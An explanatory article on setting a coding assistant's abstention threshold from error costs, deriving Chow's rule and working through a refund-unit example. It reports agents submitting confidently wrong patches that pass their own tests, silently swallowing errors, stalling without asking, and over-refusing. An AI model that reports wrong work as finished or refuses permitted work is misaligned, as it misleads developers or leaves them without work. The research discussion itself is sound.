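# When a coding assistant should guess and when it should abstain: setting the threshold by what errors cost later

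## What a coding assistant can do when it is unsure

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes or changes program code on request. Some assistants only suggest a few lines for a programmer to accept. Others, usually called agents, also run commands, edit many files and work through many steps alone before they report back. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Requests to either kind often leave something out. An assistant that lacks a fact it needs can guess, which here means delivering code that relies on something it has not established, or abstain, which means checking further, asking or declining. How sure it should be before it guesses depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and much of that harm may occur long after the assistant has finished.

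### How a change reaches users

Programmers usually write code in an editor on their own machines and keep the project's shared copy and history in a repository. A commit is one recorded set of edits in that history. On many projects, the author first submits commits as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it into the shared code. Google, for example, requires another engineer to check that a change is appropriate and does what its author claims. According to *Critique*, an account of Google's review tool, this review typically happens before the author can commit the change.

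Automated tests run code and check that it does what it should. *Continuous Integration*, Tannenbaum's chapter on Google's practice, follows a change through several rounds of them. Fast, reliable tests run before the change goes in, and slower ones run afterwards. A release candidate, which is a package of code and configuration that has passed those tests, then goes through larger tests, and sometimes human review, in trial environments. Careful teams then release it to a small share of production, the live system, before the rest. Bugs that remain after that tend to come back as reports from users or, in bad cases, the press.

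Running every test at the start would catch more problems, but engineers would spend too much of the day waiting. It would still miss some, because two changes to completely different files can each pass alone and break a test together. Tannenbaum describes this as rare for any one change but happening almost daily at Google's scale.

The glossary of ISTQB, a software testing body, defines a defect as a flaw that leaves a piece of work short of its requirements or specifications. A defect escapes when it passes through a check that could have caught it. A dependency is anything a program relies on to work. Tannenbaum's list includes not only code libraries but also services called over a network, data that a program takes in periodically, and operating systems. New code soon becomes a dependency too, as other code starts to call it or read what it has stored. This is one reason a simple change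 to a single file can have unintended effects on a whole system, as DORA's *continuous integration* guide warns.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a count by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. But among repositories that receive pull requests from agents, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

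### The refund example

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an assistant to store the refund amount whenever a customer returns an item. The database column for this accepts whole numbers, and the shop prices everything in round dollars. The assistant has read nothing that shows whether the column holds cents or whole dollars, so the right entry for a $25 item could be either 2500 or 25.

An assistant can't work out which unit this shop uses from general knowledge of payment software, because conventions differ. Stripe tells programmers on its *Supported currencies* page to give amounts in a currency's minor unit, so 1000 means 10 US dollars, but 10 means 10 yen because the yen has no smaller unit. PayPal's *Refund captured payment* page gives a refund as a decimal, such as 10.99 with the currency code USD. An assistant trained on a lot of code for one of these companies might lean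 towards that company's convention, but that would not be evidence of which convention this shop follows.

The simplest option is to guess. The assistant picks cents, writes code that stores 2500, and adds a test that refunds $25 and expects 2500. The test passes because it contains the same assumption as the code. If the rest of the shop's software treats the column as dollars, a payout program that someone writes next month will send the customer $2,500.

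The assistant can also guess and say so in its report, with a line such as "assumed cents, not confirmed". The code is just as likely to be wrong, but a developer who reads the line is more likely to correct the error the same day.

Checking means looking for the missing fact. For example, the assistant might query the database and find an earlier refund on a $40 item recorded as 4000, which shows within seconds that amounts are stored in cents. This doesn't work if the table is empty, full of invented test data, or off limits because it holds customers' records.

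The assistant can ask the developer whether the column holds cents or dollars. Answering takes a moment, but if the developer is asleep, the job may have to wait until morning. The assistant can also decline to write the refund code and explain why. No customer then receives a wrong amount, but the shop has no refund records.

Researchers classify these responses in slightly different ways. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts responses to vague queries into those that ask, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no recognition of the problem. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks at cases where a coding agent takes no action, and distinguishes asking and refusing from deferring, in which the agent only analyzes or plans and then stops. Deferring is a poor way to abstain, because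 it leaves the developer with neither the work nor a question to answer. It is better for an abstention to lead to a next step, as in *When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), a proposal for code models in which withholding an answer triggers further analysis and the model gives up only if its uncertainty stays high.

Hundredfold money errors do happen. ABC7 News' *Computer glitch leads to Bay Area 7-Eleven customers paying 100 times more* (2025) reported that in December 2025 a California driver who had bought $79.34 of gas found a charge of $7,934. About 200 customers at six stores were also overcharged within ten hours. An internal email cited a recent software update and a misplaced decimal point, and the company promised to refund customers, cover their fees and pay each of them an extra $500. ABC7 News did not link the fault to an AI assistant, and people made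 this kind of mistake long before such assistants existed.

### Three sources of doubt

Which of these options makes sense depends partly on why the assistant is unsure. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) recommends retrieving more information when documents are missing, reasoning for longer when the model's capability is limited, and asking the user when the query is ambiguous. All three problems can arise in the refund task.

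Information is missing when an answer exists but the assistant has not seen it. For example, the shop may have chosen years ago to store amounts in cents, and the old entries show this. The natural remedy is to check, and to ask the user if checking doesn't turn up the answer.

An assistant lacks ability when it has every fact and still cannot reliably produce correct code. Suppose the shop starts selling abroad. Stripe requires amounts in Icelandic krónur to have two decimal places that are always zeros, and it allows decimals in Hungarian forints for charges but not for payouts. An assistant may have read these rules and still get the rounding wrong when it splits one refund across several items. Asking the developer about units would not help, but more reasoning, more tests, or handing the job to a stronger model or a person might.

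A request has several reasonable readings when its words fit more than one intention. PayPal's record of a refund lists a gross amount, a fee and a net amount, and "the refund amount" could mean the gross or the net. The assistant cannot learn from the database which one the developer meant. The cents question can also become ambiguous in this way if the shop is new and the table is empty, because there is no existing convention to find and somebody has to choose one.

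The distinction matters because a remedy for the wrong source of uncertainty does little. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that clarification reduced a model's uncertainty most for ambiguous questions and least where the model lacked knowledge. Rathnasuriya and Yang suggest handling an underspecified prompt by generating several candidate programs and ranking them by the model's uncertainty. That seems unlikely to work for the refund column, since ranking "cents" above "dollars" adds no information about which unit the shop uses.

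*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) adds another source of uncertainty, the randomness with which a language model picks its words, so one run may produce cents and the next dollars. The paper suggests adjusting how the model samples, which should help if the model has good grounds for one answer. If it has none, less random sampling makes it choose cents every time and removes the only visible sign that it was unsure.

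Models have not been good at identifying why they are unsure. Liu and colleagues built 650 test cases with known causes, and the best of six models named the right cause 55% of the time. GPT-4o recognized 76% of the ambiguous cases but only 20% of those where its own ability was the problem; Llama 3 70B recognized 97% and 2%, respectively. The models tended to attribute their uncertainty to the question rather than to their own limits. These are old models and the cases were mostly general questions rather than programming, so the figures should not be applied to current assistants. The bias is still worth knowing about, because an assistant that mistakes inability for ambiguity will ask a question, get a good answer and fail anyway.

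### Confident errors

Some wrong guesses do hardly any harm because they fail at once. Code that does not compile, for example, cannot be turned into a runnable program until someone fixes it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) records a session in which a developer asked for more thorough tests and the agent misunderstood the function under test. Its new test expected the year 1961, but the function returned 1936. The developer's next message was the error report, so the mistake added one exchange to the session.

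A confident error is a wrong guess delivered with no sign of doubt. The code compiles, the tests pass, and the assistant reports the work as finished. One example is the refund code that stores 2500 in a column of dollars. *AIRA* (2026) describes another in AI-written code, where a program catches its own errors and keeps running. A refund that failed to convert would then be stored as a zero without any alert.

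*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) examines "silent semantic failures", which are well-formed patches (sets of edits) with the wrong meaning. Four models each attempted 50 real bug reports five times. On 19 of the 50, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed the project's tests. The five wrong patches for a bug were usually far more alike than unrelated patches are, as if the model had misread the report in the same way each time. Agreement between runs therefore shows that a model has settled on a reading, but not that the reading is correct. Newer models fix more bugs, but this limit on what repetition can show does not depend on the failure rate.

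Mehta contrasts this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never submitted anything on five tasks, and calls that failing honestly. That description may be too generous, because a simple detector of repeated commands flagged all five tasks, which looks more like an agent stuck in a loop than one that had decided to abstain. But even a stuck agent has an advantage over one that confidently submits a wrong patch, because the person waiting for the patch can tell that the bug still needs fixing.

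### The argument in four premises

From here on, "confidence" means the assistant's estimated probability that its guess is right, and the "abstention threshold" is the confidence below which it abstains.

1. Some wrong guesses escape the checks.
2. They cost more once other work rests on them.
3. The assistant can tell when it is likely to be wrong.
4. Abstaining costs less than the expected error, meaning the cost of a wrong guess weighted by its probability.

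Therefore, the more later work will depend on a guess, the surer the assistant should be before making it.

The easiest claim to support is that wrong guesses escape detection. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents develop software features in stages and graded each stage with tests the agents could not see. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7% passed the hidden tests. Among attempts at the same stage, 52.9% passed the hidden tests when the agent's own tests had passed, and 47.9% did when they had failed, so passing its own tests was weak evidence that the agent's code was correct. Human review and later testing will catch some of the errors that the agent's tests miss, but how many varies by project.

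Many engineers take it for granted that errors grow more expensive over time. Tannenbaum writes that the cost of a bug grows almost exponentially the later someone catches it, because an engineer who does not know the change has to sort out the problem, the author has to remember what the change was for, and other people are already suffering from it. These reasons are plausible, but they are not measurements, and researchers dispute the size of the effect. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) offers more direct evidence on one part of the claim, though it counts failures rather than hours or dollars. It gave ten recent agents chains of 20 requests on the same code, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code.

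It is much less certain whether an assistant can tell when it is likely to be wrong. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, agents judging finished implementations were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A threshold requires a slightly different ability, because low confidence must accompany wrong guesses more often than right ones. It may also be easier to notice a particular gap before writing code ("I have not seen the unit") than to find the flaw in a finished program. However, *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that models catch most ambiguous requirements but have limited precision, so they also flag clear ones.

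Whether abstaining is better than risking an error depends on the task. If the refund table belongs to a prototype that the shop will throw away on Friday, the developer can fix a wrong unit by editing one line, and a question wastes their time. If a payout program will read the table, the question is worth the minute it takes. Assigning numbers to the expected harm from an error and the burden of abstaining gives a formula for the threshold.

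The argument can fail in different ways, depending on which premise is false. If the checks caught every wrong guess at once, or if late repairs took no more work than early ones, the later effects of errors would be no reason to treat a payment table more cautiously than a throwaway script. If abstaining were always worse than the expected error, the assistant should guess. If errors are serious but the assistant's confidence doesn't predict whether it is right, a confidence threshold would hold back good and bad guesses alike. A team would then do better to decide by the kind of change, requiring a check on every edit to a payment table however sure the assistant seems.

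## How costs determine the threshold

Suppose developers at ten shops ask an assistant for the same refund code, and nine of the shops store amounts in cents. An assistant that knows this proportion, but nothing about each shop, can be 90% confident that each one uses cents. If it always guesses cents, one shop gets wrong code. If it always asks, ten developers each lose a little time. Guessing is better overall if one mistake does less harm than ten questions, and asking is better if it does more.

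The general rule uses the assistant's confidence, p, and two costs. L is the expected total cost of a wrong guess, accounting for how and when someone may find the error. A is the cost of abstaining, meaning the time spent and the delay. L and A must be in the same unit, such as minutes or dollars.

### Deriving the formula

Assume for now that a correct guess costs nothing. A guess is wrong with probability 1 − p and then costs L, so its expected cost is (1 − p)L. Abstaining costs A. The assistant should therefore guess when

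(1 − p)L < A.

Dividing by L gives 1 − p < A/L, which is the same as

p > 1 − A/L.

The abstention threshold is t = 1 − A/L, where A is the time it takes a developer to answer a question and L is the time it takes to fix a wrong guess. The assistant should ask when its probability of being right is below t. If a question takes three minutes and a wrong unit would take five hours to fix, A/L is 0.01 and t is 0.99. An assistant that is 90% sure should ask, because guessing would lose 30 minutes on average, compared with three minutes for the question.

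| L/A | Threshold t | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of stopping to ask. A $50,000 error and a $500 delay give the same threshold as a five-hour error and a three-minute delay, because both ratios are 100 to 1. A team can therefore set a threshold without knowing either cost exactly, as long as it can roughly estimate how many questions would cost as much as one mistake.

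The thresholds at the bottom of the table are hard to tell apart in practice. An assistant that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making 100 correct guesses in a row, so such a run is poor evidence that an assistant meets a threshold of 0.999.

If L is no greater than A, the threshold is zero or negative, and the assistant should guess however unsure it is. For example, in a throwaway prototype, fixing a wrong guess might take one minute while asking a question takes three. If L is between A and 2A, the threshold is between 0 and 0.5, so the assistant should sometimes give a guess that is more likely wrong than right.

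A correct guess usually takes time too, because somebody has to review the code. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore subtracts the cost of a correct decision from the cost of abstaining and the cost of a wrong guess before dividing. If reviewing correct code takes 2 minutes, asking first brings the total to 5, and a wrong guess brings it to 302, then A/L is (5 − 2)/(302 − 2), or 3/300, and the threshold is still 0.99.

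### Chow's rule

The formula comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, weighted the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. In 1970, Chow gave a general account of how errors trade off against rejections, cases where the machine declines to name a character.

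Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state this result, now known as Chow's rule, in modern notation. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should reject when the probability of its most likely answer is at most 1 − c. Setting c = A/L gives the formula above. They also point out that the system does not need the exact probability. With c = 0.2, it should answer whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. Like most work in the field, their paper considers only values of c below 0.5, which leaves out cases where an error costs less than twice as much as abstaining.

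The threshold is the lowest confidence at which the assistant should guess, so its average guess will be more reliable than the threshold suggests. If its confidence is accurate and spread evenly between 0.9 and 1 on the tasks where it guesses, 95% of those guesses will be right. Chow's 1970 paper expressed the same idea as a slope. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope at any point on a curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, which in Chow's version is the highest acceptable chance of error. At t = 0.9, abstaining on ten more borderline tasks prevents about one error. Further abstentions prevent fewer errors because the withheld guesses are more likely to be right. A team that only wants to keep the overall error rate below some limit needs a different way of choosing the threshold.

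Chow's 1957 paper also considered how to minimize errors at a fixed rejection rate. This may be closer to the situation of a developer who can answer only five questions a day. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting unnecessary refusals is equivalent to assigning a penalty to each one. A should therefore include the value of whatever question had to wait, as well as the minutes the developer spends answering.

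### Costs that vary from case to case

In the simplest version of Chow's rule, every error has the same cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) lets the rejection cost c(x) depend on the case x, so the system rejects when its highest probability is at most 1 − c(x). A coding assistant can apply this by recalculating A/L for each task. At 95% confidence, it would guess on a report heading where L/A is 5 but ask about a refund column where L/A is 100. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026), a theoretical paper on when a specialized system should hand work over, calls a system badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes change.

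Lei and colleagues gave each of 15,000 questions its own error cost. To set the costs, they had language models compare questions in groups of four and pick those where a failure would have the most and the least serious consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini had the higher utility score, 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it avoided more of the serious errors and refused far more of the questions that called for a refusal. Those questions made up half of the test, which probably favors a cautious model more than ordinary programming would, and the costs are models' judgments rather than measured harm. Even so, the result shows that the model with more right answers can be the worse choice when some errors are more serious than others.

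### The same rule as a test score

Some exams, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT, deduct marks for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same in tests of language models and stating the scoring rules in each question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Ordinary grading has no penalty for mistakes, so its target is zero and it rewards any guess.

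This is Chow's rule again. The expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p > t.

The penalty can be translated into L/A by measuring losses relative to a correct answer's score. "I don't know" loses 1 point, so A is 1. A mistake loses the same point and incurs the penalty, so L is 1 + t/(1 − t), or 1/(1 − t). A target of 0.9 therefore means a penalty of 9 but an L/A of 10. The two are easy to confuse, particularly because *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses L for the penalty alone. The 2025 paper also misprints the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, when its formula gives 3.

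Other papers put the same incentive on different scales. The 2026 paper mostly uses a reward for abstaining in place of a penalty for errors, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses smaller numbers throughout. For a threshold of 0.9, the scores are:

| Scale | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs counted from a right answer | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −9 | 0 |
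| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Smaller numbers | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |

In every row, the gap between a right answer and a wrong one is ten times the gap between a right answer and an abstention. Lei and colleagues' threshold, (L − C)/(1 + L), follows from the same subtraction. They give 1 point for a right answer and subtract L for a wrong one and C for an unnecessary refusal, so a wrong answer scores 1 + L less than a right one, and an unnecessary refusal scores 1 + C less.

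Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that their scheme does not distinguish between large and small errors. They considered penalties based on real harm impractical for a general test, since harm depends on the application and its users. A software team can set such penalties more easily, because it can usually find out which of its programs handle money.

### When the cost of an error is uncertain

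Even so, the team may not know L for a particular guess. Suppose the refund column is equally likely to feed only a monthly report, which would make L/A 5, or a payout program, which would make L/A 100. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) states Chow's rule in a general form, under which an assistant abstains when the expected loss from a prediction is at least the cost of abstaining. For a risk-neutral user, who cares only about the average cost, the threshold therefore depends on the mean of L. Here the mean of L/A is 52.5, so the threshold is about 0.98.

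The threshold should be calculated from the average L/A, 52.5, rather than by averaging the two thresholds, 0.80 and 0.99. With an averaged threshold of about 0.90, an assistant that was 93% sure would guess, at an expected cost of 0.07 × 52.5, or nearly four times the cost of asking. The averaged threshold is too low because t rises more slowly as L increases. Raising L/A from 52.5 to 100 adds as much expected cost as lowering it from 52.5 to 5 removes, but it moves the threshold much less.

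The assistant may also benefit from finding out what L is before deciding whether to ask. At 93% confidence, it should guess if only the report uses the column and ask if the payout program does. Searching the code for programs that read the column would show which is the case. Half the time the assistant would guess, at an expected cost of 0.35A, and otherwise it would ask, at a cost of A. The average is about 0.68A, so the search is worthwhile if it costs less than about a third as much as asking.

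The cost may also depend on which way the guess is wrong. If the assistant stores $25 as 2500 in a column of dollars, a customer may receive $2,500. If it stores $25 as 25 in a column of cents, the customer receives 25 cents and complains. Suppose the first mistake costs 100A, the second costs 10A, and the assistant is 80% sure that the column holds cents. The expected cost is 20A for guessing cents and 8A for guessing dollars, so an assistant that had to guess should choose dollars, the less likely unit. Asking costs A, so it is better than either guess.

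Rare disasters can account for most of the mean cost of a wrong guess. Suppose a wrong guess has a 99% chance of costing 5A and a 1% chance of costing 10,000A. The typical cost of 5A would justify a threshold of 0.80, but the mean is about 105A, which raises the threshold to 0.99. The disaster contributes 95% of the mean, and it is also the part a team knows least about. If its probability is 0.1% instead, the mean falls to 15A and the threshold to 0.93.

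Qian suggests designing systems that do not depend on a good estimate of how often disasters happen, because past records are a poor guide to rare events. One way is to limit how much a single failure can cost. If the payout program needed a person's approval for any large refund, and this capped the worst loss at 200A, the mean in the last example would be about 7A. The threshold would fall to 0.86, and the assistant could ask far fewer questions.

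Risk aversion raises the threshold further. A risk-averse user would rather pay a little more than the average loss than face a small chance of a very large one. A common way to model this is to value money by its logarithm, so that losing half one's money is equally bad at any level of wealth. For a shop with reserves of 200A, this hardly changes the threshold when L is 5A, but raises it from 0.990 to 0.993 when L is 100A. When L is 190A, a mistake would use up nearly all the reserves, and the acceptable chance of error falls from 1 in 190 to about 1 in 600. A large company that makes many small, unrelated guesses can therefore use a threshold close to the one based on average loss, but a small shop with a payout program should be more careful.

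### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation treats A, the cost of abstaining, as a constant, but it may depend on whether the guess would have been right. Obscure code, for example, makes errors more likely and takes longer to check. But asking a question can cost less when the guess would have been wrong, if it exposes a misunderstanding that somebody would have had to sort out anyway. Lei and colleagues' test is an extreme case: a refusal earns a full point if the question had no good answer and loses two points if it did. Their formula therefore applies only to answerable questions.

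Let L be the cost of a wrong guess, A₁ the cost of abstaining when the guess would have been right, and A₀ the cost of abstaining when it would have been wrong. The threshold becomes (L − A₀)/(L − A₀ + A₁). A₀ matters less as errors become more expensive. If L is 2 and A₁ is 1, raising A₀ from 0 to 1.5 halves the threshold from 0.67 to 0.33. If L is 100, raising A₀ from 0 to 10 lowers it only from 0.990 to 0.989. A team worried about costly mistakes should therefore concentrate on estimating A₁, the cost of an unnecessary question.

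The derivation also assumes that abstaining leads to the right answer, but a developer who replies "cents, I think" may be wrong. Soen makes the same point about systems that pass hard cases to a second model, where the second model's errors also add to the total cost. If the answer obtained by abstaining is right with probability r, and an error costs the same whoever makes it, abstaining costs A + (1 − r)L and the threshold falls to r − A/L. With a developer who is right 95% of the time and an L/A of 100, the threshold is 0.94 instead of 0.99. It never exceeds 0.95, however large L becomes, because there is no point in consulting someone less reliable than the guess. When L is very large, it is often better to look for a more reliable check, such as an old refund in the database, than to ask more people what they remember. If the assistant declines and nobody else does the work, A has to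 include the value of the missing code.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. Suppose L/A is 10 and an assistant reports 95% confidence on guesses that are right only 80% of the time. Its estimates imply that guessing has half the expected loss of asking a question, but the actual expected loss is twice that of asking. Telling models the penalty for errors does not solve this problem. When Kalai and colleagues announced penalties of 3 and 9 in their 2026 paper, four leading models from 2025 scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) points out that a model needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right and also has to compare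 that estimate with the threshold.

Even with accurate probabilities, the assistant cannot separate cases that look identical to it. In the example of the ten shops, it is 90% confident about each shop, so whatever the threshold, it either guesses for all ten or asks all ten. Qian proves more generally that a detector that cannot tell safe cases from disastrous ones lets both through at the same rate. To find the one shop that uses dollars, the assistant needs new information, such as what is in each shop's database.

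The rule considers each guess separately, which works if the guesses are independent and their costs add up. Repeated guesses often rest on the same assumption. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that amounts are in cents and relies on this in 20 places, each of which would cost 5A to correct, where A is the cost of asking a question. Each guess looks acceptable on its own because its expected cost is only 0.5A. But all 20 are right or wrong together, so their combined expected cost is 10A, and one question would settle them all. The threshold should therefore apply to the assumption rather than to each edit that uses it. Adding up separate costs can also overstate the total. If a team withdraws a whole release because of one error, a second error in the same release may add little.

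Simply adding up costs and savings fails most seriously when a loss can put an organization out of business, because later savings cannot make up for it. A shop that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of ruin with each release has about a 60% chance of surviving 500 releases, however much time it saves. In Qian's model, a system that handles possible disasters must reduce its rate of missed disasters in proportion to the size of the loss, or limit the loss.

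## What makes up the cost of a wrong guess

A wrong unit in the refund code might take one developer ten minutes to fix, or it might send hundreds of customers the wrong amount. The outcome depends largely on who notices the mistake and when. L, the expected cost of a wrong guess, is an average over all such outcomes. The easiest way to estimate L is to list the points at which somebody might find the error and work out the cost at each.

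### Adding up the stages

Many teams can manage with three stages: review, testing and production. For each one, the team estimates q, the chance that somebody first finds the error there, given that the guess is wrong. It also estimates three costs. F is the effort of finding the cause, correcting the original mistake and releasing the correction. R is the rework of other code and stored data that came to depend on the mistake. D is the damage to users, data or the business in the meantime. Then

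L = Σ q(F + R + D) + q₀D₀,

where Σ means adding up the results for all the stages. The last term covers errors that nobody ever finds: q₀ is their probability and D₀ is the damage they do. It contains no repair or rework, because nobody fixes an error they don't know about. All the probabilities, including q₀, add up to 1.

Jones's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* lists much the same possibilities: developers may correct a mistake soon after making it or much later, a customer may correct it in the shipped product, or nobody may ever correct it. Errors that nobody finds are easy to forget because no bug tracker records them. Some are harmless, such as a wrong unit in a column that no program reads, but others do damage for years. If a monthly report understates refunds by a factor of 100, the shop may keep selling a product that loses money.

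AI-written code can also add running costs that nobody treats as a bug. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3.52 million code changes at Google over a year. Processor use grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for those written mostly by people, and memory use grew about 8% more. The comparison is observational, so differences in the tasks may explain part of the gap. A function that gives the right answer but uses too much memory rarely prompts a complaint, so a company may pay for the extra memory as long as the code runs.

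L should cover only the wrong guesses that reach the team, not mistakes the assistant corrects before delivering its work. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined session transcripts from a codebase written entirely by AI. In 3.8% of the cases where Claude wrote code, it got the program's logic wrong and fixed it before committing. If a team counted these as errors caught early and easily fixed, it would set L too low.

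### The cost of a fix and the cost of a bug

In 2006, developers of Debian, a version of Linux, disabled a line of code that helped an encryption library make its keys unpredictable. Nobody noticed for nearly two years. Restoring the line was easy, but by then users had created many weak keys and had to replace them.

People who argue that late bugs are expensive often confuse the cost of fixing a bug with the cost of the damage it does. The Debian error was easy to fix but did a lot of damage. In the 7-Eleven case, the extra payments promised to overcharged customers came to about $100,000, separate from the cost of correcting the decimal point.

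The delay before an error is discovered has no term of its own in the formula, because it matters only through what happens in the meantime. If the shop pays 20 wrong refunds a day, finding the error after a week instead of a day means 140 wrong refunds instead of 20. Other developers may also have written more code that relies on the wrong unit. Adding a separate term for the delay would count the same harm twice.

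A long delay doesn't always mean a lot of damage, though. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) relays Microsoft's account of a fix it released in July 2026 for the servers in front of Microsoft 365. A bug in the fix made the servers lock up under a certain type of load. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months before the outage of November 13, which took Outlook down for most of a day. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

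The chance that a wrong guess gets past review and testing determines how often the team faces the later costs, though it isn't a cost itself. If review catches 70% of wrong guesses and testing catches five-sixths of the rest, 5% reach production.

Some expenses are harder to classify. Jones notes that when a faulty device has no internet connection, customers may have to send it back for an update. That expense belongs in F because the return is part of delivering the fix. Workarounds add to R. Suppose a developer sees payouts that are 100 times too large and makes the payout program divide by 100 instead of correcting the refund code. Customers get the right amount, but anyone who later corrects the refund code will cause underpayments unless they also find and remove the division.

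### The refund example in minutes

These invented figures show how the parts combine. Asking the developer takes 5 minutes, and fixing a wrong unit during review takes 10. Of the wrong guesses, 70% are found in review, 25% in testing and 5% in production. For now, the example leaves out rework and damage and assumes that someone eventually finds every error.

Suppose first that repair times in the three stages are in the ratio 1:5:100, so the fix takes 10, 50 or 1,000 minutes. Then

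L = 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 69.5 minutes,

and the threshold is 1 − 5/69.5, or about 0.93. If the ratio is only 1:1.2:1.6, the fix takes 10, 12 or 16 minutes. L falls to 10.8 minutes and the threshold to 0.54, so the assistant should guess when it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Suppose each production failure also does damage equal to 2,000 minutes of work. If a minute of work costs the shop a dollar, that is $2,000, which is not extreme. A shop that makes a single $2,500 payout on a $25 item loses more than that unless the customer returns the money.

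| Repair ratio | Damage per production failure | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1.2:1.6 | none | 10.8 | 0.54 |
| 1:5:100 | none | 69.5 | 0.93 |
| 1:1.2:1.6 | 2,000 minutes | 110.8 | 0.95 |
| 1:5:100 | 2,000 minutes | 169.5 | 0.97 |

The repair ratio matters a great deal when there is no damage but hardly matters when there is, because the threshold is then at least 0.95 under either ratio. Under the flatter ratio, about 1,170 minutes (less than 20 hours) of damage per production failure would raise L as much as switching to the steeper ratio. A team that handles money may therefore need a high threshold even if late repairs take barely longer than early ones.

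The share of errors that reach production matters little unless those errors do serious damage there. With the flatter ratio and no damage, raising that share from 1% to 10%, while testing catches correspondingly fewer, raises L only from 10.6 to 11.0 minutes. With the damage included, the same change raises L from about 31 to 211 minutes and the threshold from 0.84 to 0.98.

Rework has a similar effect. Suppose there is no damage, but three programs read the column by the time it is in production, and each takes an hour to change. That adds 180 minutes to 5% of the errors, or 9 minutes to L. Under the flatter ratio, the threshold rises from 0.54 to 0.75. But if the team's figures for late repairs already include changes to dependent code, adding them again would count them twice.

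The threshold also depends on whose costs the team counts. In the third row of the table, damage accounts for 100 of the 110.8 minutes, and some of it may fall on customers. A team that counted only its own developers' time would set the threshold at 0.54, which would spare them a few questions but expose other people to more damage from wrong guesses.

### Why a hundredfold repair ratio does not imply a threshold of 0.99

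L/A compares the loss from an average wrong guess with the loss from asking a question. Programmers often hear that a late fix costs 100 times as much as an early one, but that claim compares two repairs, so even if it holds, it doesn't justify an L/A of 100 or the resulting threshold of 0.99.

In the example with the 1:5:100 ratio, L/A is 69.5/5, or about 14. It is far below 100 because only one wrong guess in 20 needs the longest repair. The threshold can change even when the ratio stays the same. If every wrong guess reached production, L would be 1,000 minutes, L/A would be 200 and the threshold would be 0.995. If instead L stayed at 69.5 minutes but the developer were hard to reach and asking took 60 minutes, the threshold would be only 0.14.

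Whether late repairs really are so much more expensive is a separate question, and answering it requires studies of repair times. Even a reliable answer would supply only the F terms. A team would still need to know how many errors escape and how they affect users.

### How many errors escape

The invented figure of 70% for review is close to a recent measurement, though partly by coincidence. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI review agents on old pull requests that contained known bugs. Human reviewers had found the bugs before the merge in half of the 1,000 open-source cases, and people found them only afterwards in the other half. In its top five comments, the best agent, using Claude Opus 5, named 79.6% of the bugs found before the merge and 64.2% of those found afterwards. The overall result, 71.9%, is the average of the two,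 so it depends on the researchers' even split.

Human reviewers had let those bugs through, so the 64.2% suggests that a team using both agents and human reviewers would catch more bugs than human reviewers alone. But the test contained only bugs that somebody eventually found, and a developer still has to read the agent's comment and act on it. Agents also did much worse on code from private company repositories, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

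Older research on human review gives more reason to doubt the 70%. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors, and mainly help people share knowledge and keep code maintainable. The paper argues that coding agents should replace human inspection, so presenting human review as weak helps its case.

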